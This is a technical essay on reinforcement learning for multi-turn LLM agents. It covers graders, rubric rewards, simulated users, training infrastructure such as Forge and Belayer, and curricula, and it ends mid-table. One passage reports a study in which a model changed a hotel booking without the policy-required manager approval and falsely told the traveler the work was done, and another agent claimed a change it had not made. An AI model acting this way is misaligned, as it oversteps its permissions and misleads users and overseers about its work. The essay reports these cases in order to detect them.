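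Bai and colleagues therefore preferred a strict grader. They compared automatic verdicts with human ones on 80 episodes and found that giving the judge a rubric raised its precision, the share of episodes it passed that had really succeeded. With GPT-4o as the judge, the rubric also lowered recall, the share of real successes that it passed. Their algorithm gives failed episodes no weight, so wrongly rejecting a success only wastes a sample. Under GRPO, the same strictness would do more harm. A correct attempt that the grader rejects gets a negative advantage whenever another attempt in its group passes, so the model learns to avoid something that worked.

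Another precaution is to ignore what the agent says about its own work. Microsoft's test system ThinkingBox (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) runs an agent in an isolated copy of a business's systems with a simulated user, then inspects the records the agent left behind. In one task, a traveler wants to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. The open model Qwen3.8-27B changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money and told the traveler everything was done. Another agent told a traveler it had added a request for a quiet room when the field was still empty. A grader that read only the conversation might well have passed both.

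Kundu and Milletari also used the record check as a training reward. After 50 steps of RL on tasks outside the benchmark, the same model left the hotel booking alone in all 20 attempts. The number of tasks it passed in all 20 attempts nearly tripled, from 38 to 107 out of 507, though it still fell short of this standard on almost four-fifths of them. Checking records also catches only errors that appear in them. In τ-bench, as described earlier, an agent can get full marks without asking for the customer's consent.

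MiniMax has other ways to tie the reward to the work. For research questions, it accepts an answer only if the evidence comes from pages that the agent retrieved, since a model could otherwise learn to make up something plausible. For some financial questions, the pipeline runs the tools first and then writes a question that the output answers, so the reference answer is correct by construction. When the agent edits a spreadsheet, a separate program recalculates the formulas and compares the cells with a finished workbook. MiniMax uses these checks to decide which example episodes to keep for training.

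A sound grader can still produce a misleading reward if the environment is unrealistic. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter assistant in conversations with a language model told to play a human user. Two other models scored each finished conversation. Training raised the average score on new conversations with the same simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. People then talked to two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply each time. They preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance.

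The people in this study were all working on pieces of writing, and the trained assistant did slightly better on WildBench, an automatic test built from real conversations. It had probably learned something, but far less than you would expect from a 20-point gain. The judges can't be the main cause, because the same two judges scored another run, with a different simulated user, whose assistant people did prefer. A developer who checks the grader carefully can therefore still miss why the reward rises with so little real improvement.

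### Work without a single right answer

Many jobs can't be scored by comparing records. If the agent builds an application, a test can show that it starts, but whether it is pleasant to use is partly a matter of taste. MiniMax has a second agent check that the application installs and loads, click through its main functions, and then judge its layout and colors. An application that doesn't run fails immediately, regardless of its design.

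Memos and legal chronologies have even less to test. The common approach is a rubric written for the individual task. A judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is usually a weighted share of the criteria met:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,m_k}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad m_k\in\{0,1\}$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if the work meets criterion $k$, and $w_k$ is the importance of that criterion. A judge that gives a single overall mark has to weigh everything at once, and a confident tone can sway it. Separate yes-or-no questions reduce that risk. *Rubrics as Rewards* reports that its best variant achieved relative gains over training with single overall marks of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and up to 7% on the science test GPQA-Diamond. Both benchmarks score one answer at a time, so these results support rubrics in general more than the use of rubrics in long episodes.

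In developing Ultramarine 1 Flash, a model announced in October 2026, the company Paper Instruments applied rubrics to agents that produce office documents. All figures given here for the model come from the company. *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes the training as large-scale RL on an open model, GLM-5.3 Flash, with synthetic tasks from finance, law, consulting and operations.

The company considered using recorded requests from real users but found them too ambiguous. Someone who asks for the profit margins of the top ten medical technology companies may mean the top ten by revenue. A rubric based on that person's reaction would penalize an agent that reasonably ranked them by market value. Tasks written by experts avoid this ambiguity but are expensive to check and to produce in large numbers. Synthetic tasks let the company choose the mix of subjects and filter for difficulty.

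Most of the skill lies in wording the criteria. In one task, the agent has to write to a company's board about a new financial forecast. The board can approve part of the proposal now, but lawyers still have to clear the rest. Requiring the phrase "sole forecast basis" in a particular position rejects good notes that are worded differently, while a criterion that asks for a "useful forecast update" accepts notes that don't mention the legal review. Paper Instruments settled on a criterion that names both parts of the proposal and requires the note to keep them separate, but allows any wording.

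The table compares the finished model with the one it started from.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 Flash | Ultramarine 1 Flash | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI Knowledge Work (internal) | 52.0 | 59.3 | 7.3 |
| JobBench | 56.3 | 62.9 | 6.6 |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 4.2 |
| FrontierFinance | 50.7 | 53.3 | 2.6 |
| DiligenceBench | 48.2 | 50.6 | 2.4 |
| AutomationBench | 48.8 | 50.2 | 1.4 |

The average gain is 4.1 points, or 3.4 without the company's own benchmark, where the gain is largest. Comparing the finished model with its base also can't show how much of the gain came from the rubrics rather than the tasks or the amount of training. Paper Instruments emphasizes that Ultramarine beats Claude Fable 5 on the internal benchmark and costs $0.13 per task, compared with $8.19, but on the same chart Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra score about five or six points higher than Ultramarine. The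 results are decent evidence that RL can improve work with no answer key, but the gains are modest, and a language model that writes or applies a rubric may share some of the trained model's blind spots.

### Training on conversations

Human conversation partners are the hardest part of the environment to supply. If one update uses 64 tasks with eight attempts at each, and each conversation takes five minutes, the update needs about 43 hours of people's time. A run of 200 updates needs more than 8,000 hours. The eight attempts also ought to start from the same point, but a person who has already explained the problem will explain it differently the next time.

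The usual shortcut is to train the model on only the last reply of a stored conversation. As in the refund example, the model gets little practice with situations that its own earlier replies would have created. In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) call this mismatch between training and test inputs *covariate shift*. Three projects from 2024 and 2025 tried to improve on this shortcut, and all used language models as the other speaker.

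Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, changed what the grader compares. They argue that nobody can tell whether a clarifying question was a good move before seeing the reply, so the grader should choose between two complete conversations. Ordinary RLHF would convert these choices into a reward model, which assumes that every conversation has a fixed quality on a single scale. Their algorithm, MTPO, can do without that assumption. It trains the policy to produce conversations that the grader prefers to those of its own current version. In the idealized form, each round changes the probability of a reply $y$ after a history $x$ as follows:

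$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\mu(y\mid x)^{\alpha\eta}\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha\eta}\;e^{\eta\,Q_t(x,y)}$$

$Q_t(x,y)$ is the chance that a conversation continuing with $y$ will beat a fresh one generated by the current policy, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\mu$. The step size is $\eta$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull towards $\mu$. Shani and colleagues prove that the idealized procedure converges to a policy that no alternative beats more than half the time when the comparison includes the penalty.

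In one test of a practical version of MTPO, a teacher model had to explain a topic to a student model with its own learning habits. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences. In the single-turn baseline, a judge compared two possible replies at one point in the conversation and estimated their effect on the whole conversation. The best version of MTPO beat single-turn RLHF in 72.3% of comparisons with a 770-million-parameter model and in 95.1% with a 3-billion-parameter model.

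Only part of that gain came from judging whole conversations. Shani and colleagues also trained a policy with an ordinary reward model on whole-conversation preferences. At 770 million parameters, it beat the single-turn version 54.8% of the time, so most of the advantage at that size came from dropping the reward model. At the larger size, it won 82.0% of the time. No people took part, and the same Gemini model supplied the training preferences and judged the final comparisons. The experiment therefore shows that the method can learn Gemini's preferences about teaching, which may differ from students'.

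REFUEL, the method of Gao and colleagues, keeps a reward model for whole conversations but avoids training a critic. The current policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. It then writes two different replies, $y$ and $y'$, and finishes the conversation separately from each. Training adjusts the new policy $\pi$ so that, as nearly as possible,

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right)\approx r(\tau)-r(\tau')$$

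where $s$ is the shared history and $r(\tau)$ and $r(\tau')$ are the rewards of the two finished conversations. If the conversation that continued from $y$ ended better, $y$ becomes more likely relative to $y'$, in proportion to the difference. Luck in the later turns affects any single pair, but it averages out over many. The method depends on going back to the same moment twice. That is trivial with a simulated user, since the trainer just feeds in the same text again, and impossible with a person.

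The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the assistant and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as the simulated user. REFUEL beat DPO and REBEL, two methods designed for single turns, according to GPT-4's judgments, and its advantage was greater in later turns. This fits the argument about covariate shift, because a first reply has no earlier replies that could differ from those in the training data. In long conversations, the smaller model trained with REFUEL also beat the 70-billion-parameter model, but it was trained and tested with the same simulated user.

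*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of the three projects that tested its assistants on people. It scores a reply by simulating up to three further turns with GPT-4o-mini as the user. The reward combines task success, a penalty for making the user read and write a lot, and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. A question that delays the answer can therefore earn a high reward if it improves the next few turns.

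The base model was again a Llama with 8 billion parameters. In simulated conversations, it solved 11.0% of the math problems, 12.5% when its prompt told it to ask questions, and 16.5% after the best form of training. The share of its code that passed tests rose from 9.3% to 11.0% with the prompt and to 13.0% with the same training. On document editing, Wu and colleagues also compared their forward-looking reward with ones that scored only the immediate reply. Their reward led to better documents, shorter conversations and higher engagement ratings. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used assistants without this training.

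### How simulated users differ from people

CollabLLM's simulated user was a language model told to play a person. Suh and colleagues used the same kind of partner in their experiment and found no benefit. These results conflict, but the studies differ in the size of the assistant, the model that played the user and the reward. For example, Suh and colleagues, unlike CollabLLM, didn't reward short conversations or compare the result with a reference answer. Instructions to play a person may be enough when the reward is well designed, but neither study tests that directly.

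Suh and colleagues changed only the simulated user in their experiment. One simulator was a model fine-tuned on the users' side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with the models behind ChatGPT. People preferred the assistant trained with this simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to one trained with a model role-playing the user 57.3% of the time. Giving the role-playing model realistic opening messages and varied personalities improved results on WildBench but didn't close the gap. A larger, newer role-playing model brought no significant gain, while a larger fine-tuned simulator did help. The researchers suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without becoming more like a typical user. On math and coding, where good answers depend less on understanding the user, the choice of simulator made no significant difference.

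*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer across 165 τ-bench tasks. The models were too polite and cooperative. They gave all their details at once, seldom expressed uncertainty, and quietly tried another approach when the agent made a mistake, where a person would have complained. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated customers than with people. On an index of resemblance from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The people were also following a script, so the simulators may differ even more from customers with real problems.

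Models built to imitate users did worse on this index than ordinary models. UserLM-8B, whose recipe Suh and colleagues followed for their successful simulator, scored 62.0, well below GPT-4o's 71.2. That may be partly because UserLM-8B learned from open-ended chat, while the index covers customer service. Resemblance to real users on such measures may also be a poor guide to how useful a simulator is for training. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks too, and reported some early success from pairing simulators whose weaknesses differ.

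By late 2026, training on conversations is well established for tasks whose results are recorded in a database. ThinkingBox and the τ-bench experiments show that models improve when trained with simulated customers, because the database records provide a reliable reward even when the customer is too easygoing. However, Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that τ-bench's pass-or-fail reward had little connection with people's ratings of an agent, so more training on that reward may do little to improve people's experience of the service.

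For open-ended conversation, the best source of feedback is a product that many people already use. MiniMax trains its models for long role-play conversations on its own customers' reactions, which it first corrects statistically for bias. Researchers without a popular product must rely on conversation collections such as WildChat. The version that Suh and colleagues used for training contains only conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024.

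## What it costs to run an episode

Even with a good environment and a reliable grader, the trainer has to run the model in that environment thousands of times. Each training step in multi-turn RL takes time and computing power to generate tokens, wait for tools or people to respond, reread a history that grows with every turn, and update the model on the finished episodes. Single-turn training involves almost no waiting, and the model reads a short prompt only once.

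Writing is slow because the model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Servers therefore write for many episodes at once, so that the episodes share each fetch. Reading is much faster per token because the whole input is available from the start and the chip can process it in parallel. The update also runs in parallel but takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as reading. Waiting takes no arithmetic, but it can leave expensive chips idle.

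### An illustration: 512 answers and 512 episodes

The figures below are an illustration rather than measurements. They rest on these assumptions:

- Each batch has 64 tasks with eight attempts at each, or 512 attempts in all.
- A single answer has a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an output of 1,000 tokens.
- A 50-turn episode also begins with a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The model writes 200 tokens per turn, and the environment returns 800 tokens after every turn except the last. Everything stays in the history.
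- The model writes 50 tokens per second in each episode, and every response from the environment takes five seconds. The hardware has room for all 512 attempts at once. Reading and grading take no time.
- Reading or writing a token takes one unit of arithmetic, and updating on it takes three. This leaves out the extra arithmetic that long texts need, so it understates the cost of the long episodes.

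At turn $k$ the history is $1{,}000k$ tokens long. A server that reprocesses the whole history at every turn processes $1{,}000\times(1+2+\dots+50)=1{,}275{,}000$ input tokens per episode. Caching the earlier computation reduces this to the 40,200 tokens that come from outside the model.

| Per batch of 512 | Single answers | 50-turn episodes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 0.51 million | 5.12 million | 10 |
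| Tokens read, earlier work kept | 0.51 million | 20.6 million | 40 |
| Tokens read, history reread every turn | 0.51 million | 653 million | 1,275 |
| Tokens in the update, one sequence per episode | 1.02 million | 25.7 million | 25 |
| Tokens in the update, one sequence per turn | 1.02 million | 658 million | 643 |
| Time until the batch is complete | 20 seconds | 445 seconds | 22 |

Under these assumptions, the long episodes need about 25 times as much arithmetic as the single answers if the software never processes the same text twice, and about 640 times as much if it always starts again from the beginning. Of the 445 seconds, the model spends 200 writing and 245 waiting for the environment.

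The total time is realistic. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 460.8 seconds for an episode of agent training and notes that a whole training step can take tens of minutes. The total agrees with that median partly by luck, since real episodes differ widely in the number and length of their turns.

In 2021 an episode like this would not have fit in GPT-3's context window, which held only 2,048 tokens. WebGPT stayed within that limit by using written summaries, which also kept the input from growing with every turn.

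Processing each token also takes less computation now, relative to the size of the model. GPT-3 used all 175 billion of its parameters for every token. MiniMax's M2 is a *mixture of experts*, a network with many small parts, only a few of which process any given token. It uses 9.8 billion of its 229.9 billion parameters per token. M4, a much larger model that MiniMax released in late 2026, uses 66 billion of 2.74 trillion. Both models therefore need well under half the arithmetic per token that WebGPT's largest model did, although the hardware still has to store all their parameters.

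### Why one slow episode holds up the rest

In *synchronous* training, the trainer starts a batch of episodes, waits for all of them to finish, updates the model and starts the next batch. This works well for single answers, which take similar amounts of time, but agent episodes can last from seconds to hours, according to MiniMax's *Forge* (2026), which describes the software the company built to train M2.5.

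Suppose 511 of the episodes in the illustration take 445 seconds each and the other one takes an hour, perhaps because the agent started a slow test suite. The whole batch then takes an hour, and the slots for running episodes are in use for only about an eighth of that time on average.

Even infrequent long episodes can cause delays, because GRPO can't compute the advantages for a task until the slowest attempt at it has finished. If one attempt in twenty is slow, about a third of all groups of eight contain at least one.

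*Asynchronous* training avoids the wait by having some machines run episodes continuously while others update the model on finished episodes. Some episodes then come from an older version of the model, which introduces errors. The order in which episodes finish causes a separate problem.

A trainer might start 1,000 episodes together, half taking two minutes and the other half taking an hour, and update the model on every 100 that finish. The first five updates would come within minutes and use only the short tasks. The other five would come almost an hour later and use only the long ones. Short tasks are often easier, so the model tends to train on easy tasks first and hard ones later. MiniMax reports that this shift in the training data destabilizes the updates. Each update uses an unrepresentative sample, even though the trainer eventually uses every episode and the mixture would even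 out over a long run.

### Forge's windowed queue

Forge uses a compromise between waiting for every episode in order and taking whichever finishes first. It puts the episodes in a queue in the order they started and lets the trainer take finished episodes only from a window at the front. In MiniMax's example, the window covers 30% of the queue.

In a queue of ten episodes, the window covers three. Suppose all ten start together and finish within five minutes, except number 2, which takes 30, and number 6, which takes 25.

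1. The window first covers episodes 1 to 3. Episode 1 finishes, the trainer takes it, and the window moves to episodes 2 to 4.
2. Episodes 3 and 4 finish, and the trainer takes both without waiting for episode 2.
3. Episodes 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10 have also finished, but they are outside the window and have to stay in the queue. The window can't move until episode 2 is done.
4. After 30 minutes, episode 2 finishes. The window moves to episodes 5 to 7, all of which are now ready, and then on to the rest.

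After five minutes, the trainer has three episodes. It would have had one if it took episodes in strict order, and eight short ones if it took them as they finished. The window reduces waiting while limiting how far quick episodes can get ahead. In a queue of 1,000 with a window of 300, at most 299 later episodes can overtake the one at the front.

The window reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, since the first three episodes in the example are still all short. The trainer also still has to wait if the episode at the front takes longer than everything else in the window. A wider window reduces waiting but increases bias, and the best width presumably depends on how much the episodes vary in length. MiniMax's post doesn't compare the speed of the three rules, so it is unclear how much time the window saved in practice.

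Training the agent to work faster also shortens the wait. MiniMax adds a reward for finishing a task in less time than other attempts. An agent that needs five independent searches, each taking five seconds, can save 20 seconds by running them at the same time. A reward based only on correct results doesn't favor the faster approach.

### Processing repeated text once

Most of the avoidable computation in the illustration comes from processing the same input repeatedly. The input at turn 50 contains the whole input from turn 49, which contains the whole input from turn 48, and so on.

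In a simple conversation, the trainer can avoid this during the update by treating the episode as one long sequence. But many agents edit their history, dropping old search results or replacing a long stretch of work with a summary, so later inputs no longer simply extend earlier ones. Forge also trains agents whose internals it can't access. These agents send requests to the model through a gateway, which records each request and reply. This naturally produces many separate samples, each containing a long history and one new turn.

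Forge reduces the repetition with a method that MiniMax calls prefix tree merging:

1. The software finds samples that begin with the same tokens and arranges them as a tree. The shared beginning is the trunk, and a new branch starts wherever the texts differ.
2. The model processes the trunk once. A special version of attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, lets each branch use the trunk and its own tokens but no other branch.
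3. The software separates the samples again and calculates each one's contribution to the update as usual.

MiniMax reports that merging made training 40 times faster and gave results mathematically identical to processing each sample separately. The speedup is relative to a trainer that recomputes every sample from the beginning. For an episode of $n$ equally long turns in which nothing leaves the history, merging reduces the number of tokens by a factor of about $(n+1)/2$. This factor is about 25 for the 50-turn episodes in the illustration, and it would take about 79 turns to reach 40. The reported speedup is therefore plausible for long episodes, but MiniMax doesn't describe the workload behind it.

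The gain would be much smaller for a trainer that already treats each conversation as one sequence. In the illustration, such a trainer could still merge the 1,000-token prompt shared by the eight attempts at a task, but this would save less than 2% of the tokens.

Merging also speeds up only the update. Suppose a synchronous step spends 30 minutes running episodes and 10 minutes updating the model. Making the update 40 times faster would shorten the step by about a quarter, from 40 minutes to just over 30.

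Running the episodes involves the same kind of repetition, and the remedy is a cache. As a model reads a text, it computes a set of intermediate numbers for every token, called keys and values, and needs them again for every later token. If the server keeps them between turns, it has to read only the new text. In the illustration, this reduces the reading from 1,275,000 tokens per episode to 40,200, or by a factor of about 32. This saving depends on several conditions:

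- The beginning of the text has to stay exactly the same. If an agent deletes an early search result, the server has to recompute everything after that point.
- The cache has to survive the wait. While a test suite runs for ten minutes, the episode's keys and values take up memory that other episodes could use.
- The next request has to reach a machine that has the cache or can fetch it.
- The model must not have changed. After an update, the old keys and values no longer match the new parameters, so the server has to recompute them or accept a small error.

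Forge handles the second and third conditions by keeping a shared store of cached histories on a distributed file system. For each request, a scheduler compares the wait for a machine that already has the history with the overhead of moving the history to another machine. Attempts at the same task can share the cache of their common prompt. MiniMax doesn't report the store's savings separately.

MiniMax later changed the model itself to reduce the memory needed for caching. It reports that M4's new attention mechanism needs only a quarter as much cache per token as the previous version. M4 can also keep most of the cache on solid-state drives, which are slower than the memory next to the chip but hold much more, because the software determines in advance which parts of the cache the next layer will need.

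Forge also uses *speculative decoding* to speed up writing, which caching doesn't do. Small modules predict the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than writing them one by one. The speedup disappears if the predictions are usually wrong, and RL keeps changing what the main model writes, so MiniMax continues training the modules during the run. It also assigns reading and writing to separate groups of machines, so that processing one agent's long history doesn't delay another agent's reply.

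### When a sandbox fails

Long episodes give hardware and software more time to fail. Zhou, Hu and colleagues introduced faults with a probability of 0.5% into an existing agent training set-up, and the faults affected about 9% of the episodes. If each action carries a 0.5% risk, this is the share expected for episodes of about 19 actions, and it would rise to about 22% with 50 actions. The researchers also found that if 1% of actions in the environment fail, running the episodes takes 48.7% longer, because the usual response to a failure is to restart the whole episode.

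Some faults waste time and also spoil the training data. In one Belayer experiment, researchers injected an out-of-memory error into the container of an agent that was looking for a bug in a program. The agent treated the error as part of the task, started working on the supposed memory problem and never reached the real bug. A grader would mark such an episode as a failure, and the training update would discourage a line of work that may have been going well.

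Repeating the failed action isn't always safe either. If the connection drops while the agent is refunding the broken kettle, it may be unclear whether the refund went through, and a second attempt could pay the customer twice.

Belayer, a system built by Zhou, Hu and colleagues, saves a copy of the container's files and running programs together with the matching point in the conversation. Because saving takes time, the system does it while the model is writing its next turn and the container is idle. After a failure, the episode resumes from the last copy, which made recovery from environment failures 1.5 to 3.5 times faster. If a server running the model fails, a standby takes over, up to 42 times faster than a complete restart. The tests covered models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on math and software tasks. Belayer works only if the agent can't change anything outside its container,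 because restoring the container doesn't undo outside actions such as booking a flight.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes an open model from the chip maker NVIDIA, breaks down the software failures in a large production run. The servers that generate text caused 56% of them, and sandboxes and tool calls caused 36%. Single-turn RLHF on text also needs generation servers, but it doesn't need sandboxes or tool calls. Restarting was slow at first. Engineers cut compilation after a cold start from almost 39 minutes to less than half a minute, and cut the time to start the generation servers across several machines from 25 minutes to 9.5.

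MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (December 4, 2026) describes RL for a model with about 3 trillion parameters and a million-token context, using a cluster of 10,000 AI accelerator chips and on the order of a million sandboxes. At that size some part is always broken, so the system has to keep running despite failures. MiniMax says it built fault tolerance into the training and generation software, the clusters and the sandboxes, and that a single failure in any of them no longer interrupts training.

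### Cost per episode and number of episodes

The cost of training is the cost of one episode times the number of episodes. MiniMax makes a similar distinction when it defines the yield of agent training as throughput (tokens processed per second) times sample efficiency (improvement per sample). Caching, merging, better queues and quick recovery all increase throughput, but they don't make an episode more informative.

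The difference matters because a long episode with an outcome reward produces only one score. At the speeds in the illustration, one place on the hardware yields 180 scores an hour from single answers and about eight from 50-turn episodes. Better engineering can raise the second number, but each score still covers 50 turns. Reducing the number of long episodes needed requires other changes, such as WebGPT's extra answering-only episodes or ArCHer's reuse of old data.

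The cost of episodes may also help explain why laboratories preferred single-turn training. A laboratory without this software would have faced a cost closer to 640-fold than 25-fold, for a method that had brought WebGPT only a modest gain. But queues, caches and trees are ordinary tools, and a large laboratory could probably have built much of Forge years earlier if it had thought the effort worthwhile. This favors the view that laboratories had easier ways to improve their models over the view that multi-turn training had to wait for a new algorithm.

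Faster episodes help least when the model almost never succeeds. If it completes a task once in a thousand attempts, the trainer needs a thousand episodes on average to get one success, or about 124 hours of running time at 445 seconds each. Software that runs twice as fast cuts that to 62 hours, but 999 of the thousand still end in failure.

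## Getting enough successes to learn from

A model can be fairly good at every step of a long task and still rarely complete it. If a task takes 20 turns with no room for error, a model that gets each turn right 90% of the time succeeds in $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of its attempts. At 80% per turn, it succeeds in about 1.2%.

With outcome rewards, a low success rate also slows learning. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, and $p$ is the success rate, the policy gradient becomes

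$$\nabla_\theta J=p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\mid\text{success}\big]$$

where $\log\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the model's own tokens in the episode. The expected update is the average direction that successful episodes point in, multiplied by $p$. A model that never succeeds gets no direction at all, however many failures the trainer collects.

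GRPO partly compensates for rare successes by dividing each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A lone success in a group of eight gets an advantage of about +2.65, compared with +1 when half the group succeeds. But the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns the same reward. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight contains both outcomes is $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$.

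| Reliability per turn | Success, 20 turns | Useful groups, 20 turns | Success, 50 turns | Useful groups, 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 80% | 61% | 98% |
| 95% | 36% | 97% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 90% | 12% | 65% | 0.5% | 4% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 9% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

At 80% reliability per turn over 20 turns, the trainer runs about 90 episodes on average for each group it can learn from. At the 445 seconds per episode assumed earlier, those episodes add up to about 11 hours of running time.

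These figures assume that errors are independent, that the agent never recovers from one, and that every task is equally hard. Recovery raises the success rate. An agent that is 90% reliable at each step but repairs half its mistakes succeeds 36% of the time, the same as one that is 95% reliable and repairs none. Wang and Ammanabrolu found something similar in TextWorld, a text adventure game. On quests that need four steps, an untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 5% of the time when limited to six steps, and 17% when allowed 16. Differences in task difficulty make learning harder. If a 12% average comes from a few tasks that the model always solves and many that it never solves, no group contains both successes and failures.

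### Imitation before RL

The usual remedy is to train the model to imitate successful episodes before RL begins. Even a modest amount of imitation can help a lot, because increasing reliability per turn from 80% to 90% makes success over 20 turns about ten times as likely and useful groups about seven times as common.

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The original model averaged 2.7% on three benchmarks of software repair and terminal work (completing tasks by typing commands into a computer). RL alone raised its score to 3.6%. Training it to imitate about 10,000 episodes recorded from a stronger model raised the score to 15.1%, and RL after that raised it to 21.7%. RL therefore added 6.6 points after imitation, compared with 0.9 without it.

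How much imitation to do depends on how much of the training budget each demonstration uses. Wang and Ammanabrolu set a budget of 1,000 units, counting each demonstration as ten units and each RL episode as one. They used perfect solutions as demonstrations, trained on the four-step quests, and also tested on eight-step quests in a larger world. The first row below exceeds the budget and is included for comparison.

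| Demonstrations | RL episodes | Four-step, before RL | Four-step, after RL | Eight-step, before RL | Eight-step, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 17% | 88% | 1% | 12% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 17% | 54% | 1% | 11% |
| 20 | 800 | 59% | 62% | 15% | 15% |
| 40 | 600 | 75% | 72% | 51% | 44% |
| 60 | 400 | 71% | 85% | 53% | 59% |
| 80 | 200 | 94% | 95% | 29% | 35% |
| 100 | 0 | 95% | – | 55% | – |

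Wang and Ammanabrolu recommend 60 demonstrations and 400 episodes, and conclude that RL remains essential for robustness. Their results support using demonstrations much more strongly than they support that particular split. Sixty demonstrations and 400 episodes nearly matched 5,000 episodes of RL alone on the four-step quests and did far better on the longer ones. But 100 demonstrations without any RL scored ten points higher than the recommended split on the four-step quests and only four points lower on the longer ones. The results are also noisy. RL made the model with 40 demonstrations slightly worse, and the model with 80 did much worse on long quests than the models next to it in the table.

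Demonstrations from the wrong domain can be harmful. When Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a model on 3,553 demonstrations from the household game ALFWorld and then ran RL in TextWorld, the policy quickly collapsed. The same happened in the other direction. They suggest that habits from one game conflict with how actions work in the other.

OpenAI had already prepared WebGPT with imitation in 2021, so a shortage of successes can't explain why RL added so little there.

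### Choosing tasks the model sometimes solves

Trainers can also change which tasks they use. When a model solves a task half the time, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. Trainers can run a few attempts at each task and drop the tasks where every attempt gets the same reward. Some also use this kind of filtering to prevent collapse.

Filtering takes compute because the trainer must run the attempts to find out which tasks to keep, and the set of tasks worth keeping changes as the model improves. The filter also can't distinguish very hard tasks from impossible ones. If a model solves a task 1.2% of the time, eight attempts in a row will all fail 91% of the time. Some tasks are impossible because their tests require something that the instructions never mention. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to audit terminal tasks for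 such faults. One pass accepted 5,902 tasks, rejected 5,847 and marked 3,251 as borderline.

Moderately difficult tasks aren't enough by themselves to improve a model's benchmark scores. Raoof and colleagues ran RL from the same starting model on eight sources of tasks and kept everything else fixed. The final benchmark averages ranged from 14.1% to 21.7%, and only two of the eight beat the starting model's 15.1% by more than the usual two-point variation between runs. The best source consisted of short, moderately difficult programming puzzles that had been rewritten as single Python functions with tests. On another source, made of bugs from real projects, the average training reward rose from about 0.21 to 0.46, which is close to ideal by the arithmetic above, but the benchmark average rose only to 15.6%. The model had plenty of successes to learn from, but what it learned apparently didn't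 carry over to the benchmarks.

Skills from easy tasks sometimes carry over to hard ones. In TextWorld, RL on four-step quests alone raised success on eight-step quests from 1% to 12%. With eight attempts per group, this would increase the share of groups with at least one success from about 8% to 64%, so training could then move directly to the longer quests.

Another option is to give partial credit on tasks that the model can't yet finish. Yang and colleagues found complete successes too rare on many of their tasks, so they set the reward to the number of tests passed divided by 20. An agent that passes ten of 20 tests gets 0.5, and one that passes two of four gets 0.1. They used the count instead of the percentage because harder tasks in their collection usually have more tests, and passing ten of 20 usually takes more work than passing two of four. The agent still gets only one score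 at the end of the episode, but failed attempts can now get different scores. However, this reward also gives the agent a reason to keep going just to pass more tests, and in earlier experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the episodes grew uncontrollably long.

### Lengthening episodes gradually

Trainers can limit the number of turns instead of changing the tasks. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, describe a method called ScalingInter-RL, which begins with a low limit and raises it in stages:

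$$h_{t+1}=h_t+\delta_h$$

Here $h_t$ is the maximum number of turns in phase $t$, and $\delta_h$ is the increase after a fixed number of training steps. The researchers timed the changes based on the total length of an ordinary RL run and didn't tune them extensively.

They developed the method after comparing fixed turn limits on a task that requires repeated web searches. With a limit of ten turns, the model improved quickly and then collapsed. With a limit of five, training was stable, but performance stopped improving at a lower level. Raising the limit in stages avoided both problems and saved computation, because the early episodes were short.

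A low turn limit works partly by filtering out harder tasks. The agent gets its early rewards from tasks it can finish in a few turns, and it has less time to wander. But the limit also makes longer tasks impossible, which would explain the ceiling.

The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, which had no demonstrations before RL. WebArena is a set of working copies of websites, TextCraft is a crafting game, BabyAI is a grid world with text instructions, and SciWorld simulates simple science experiments.

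| Environment | Before RL | Ordinary RL | ScalingInter-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
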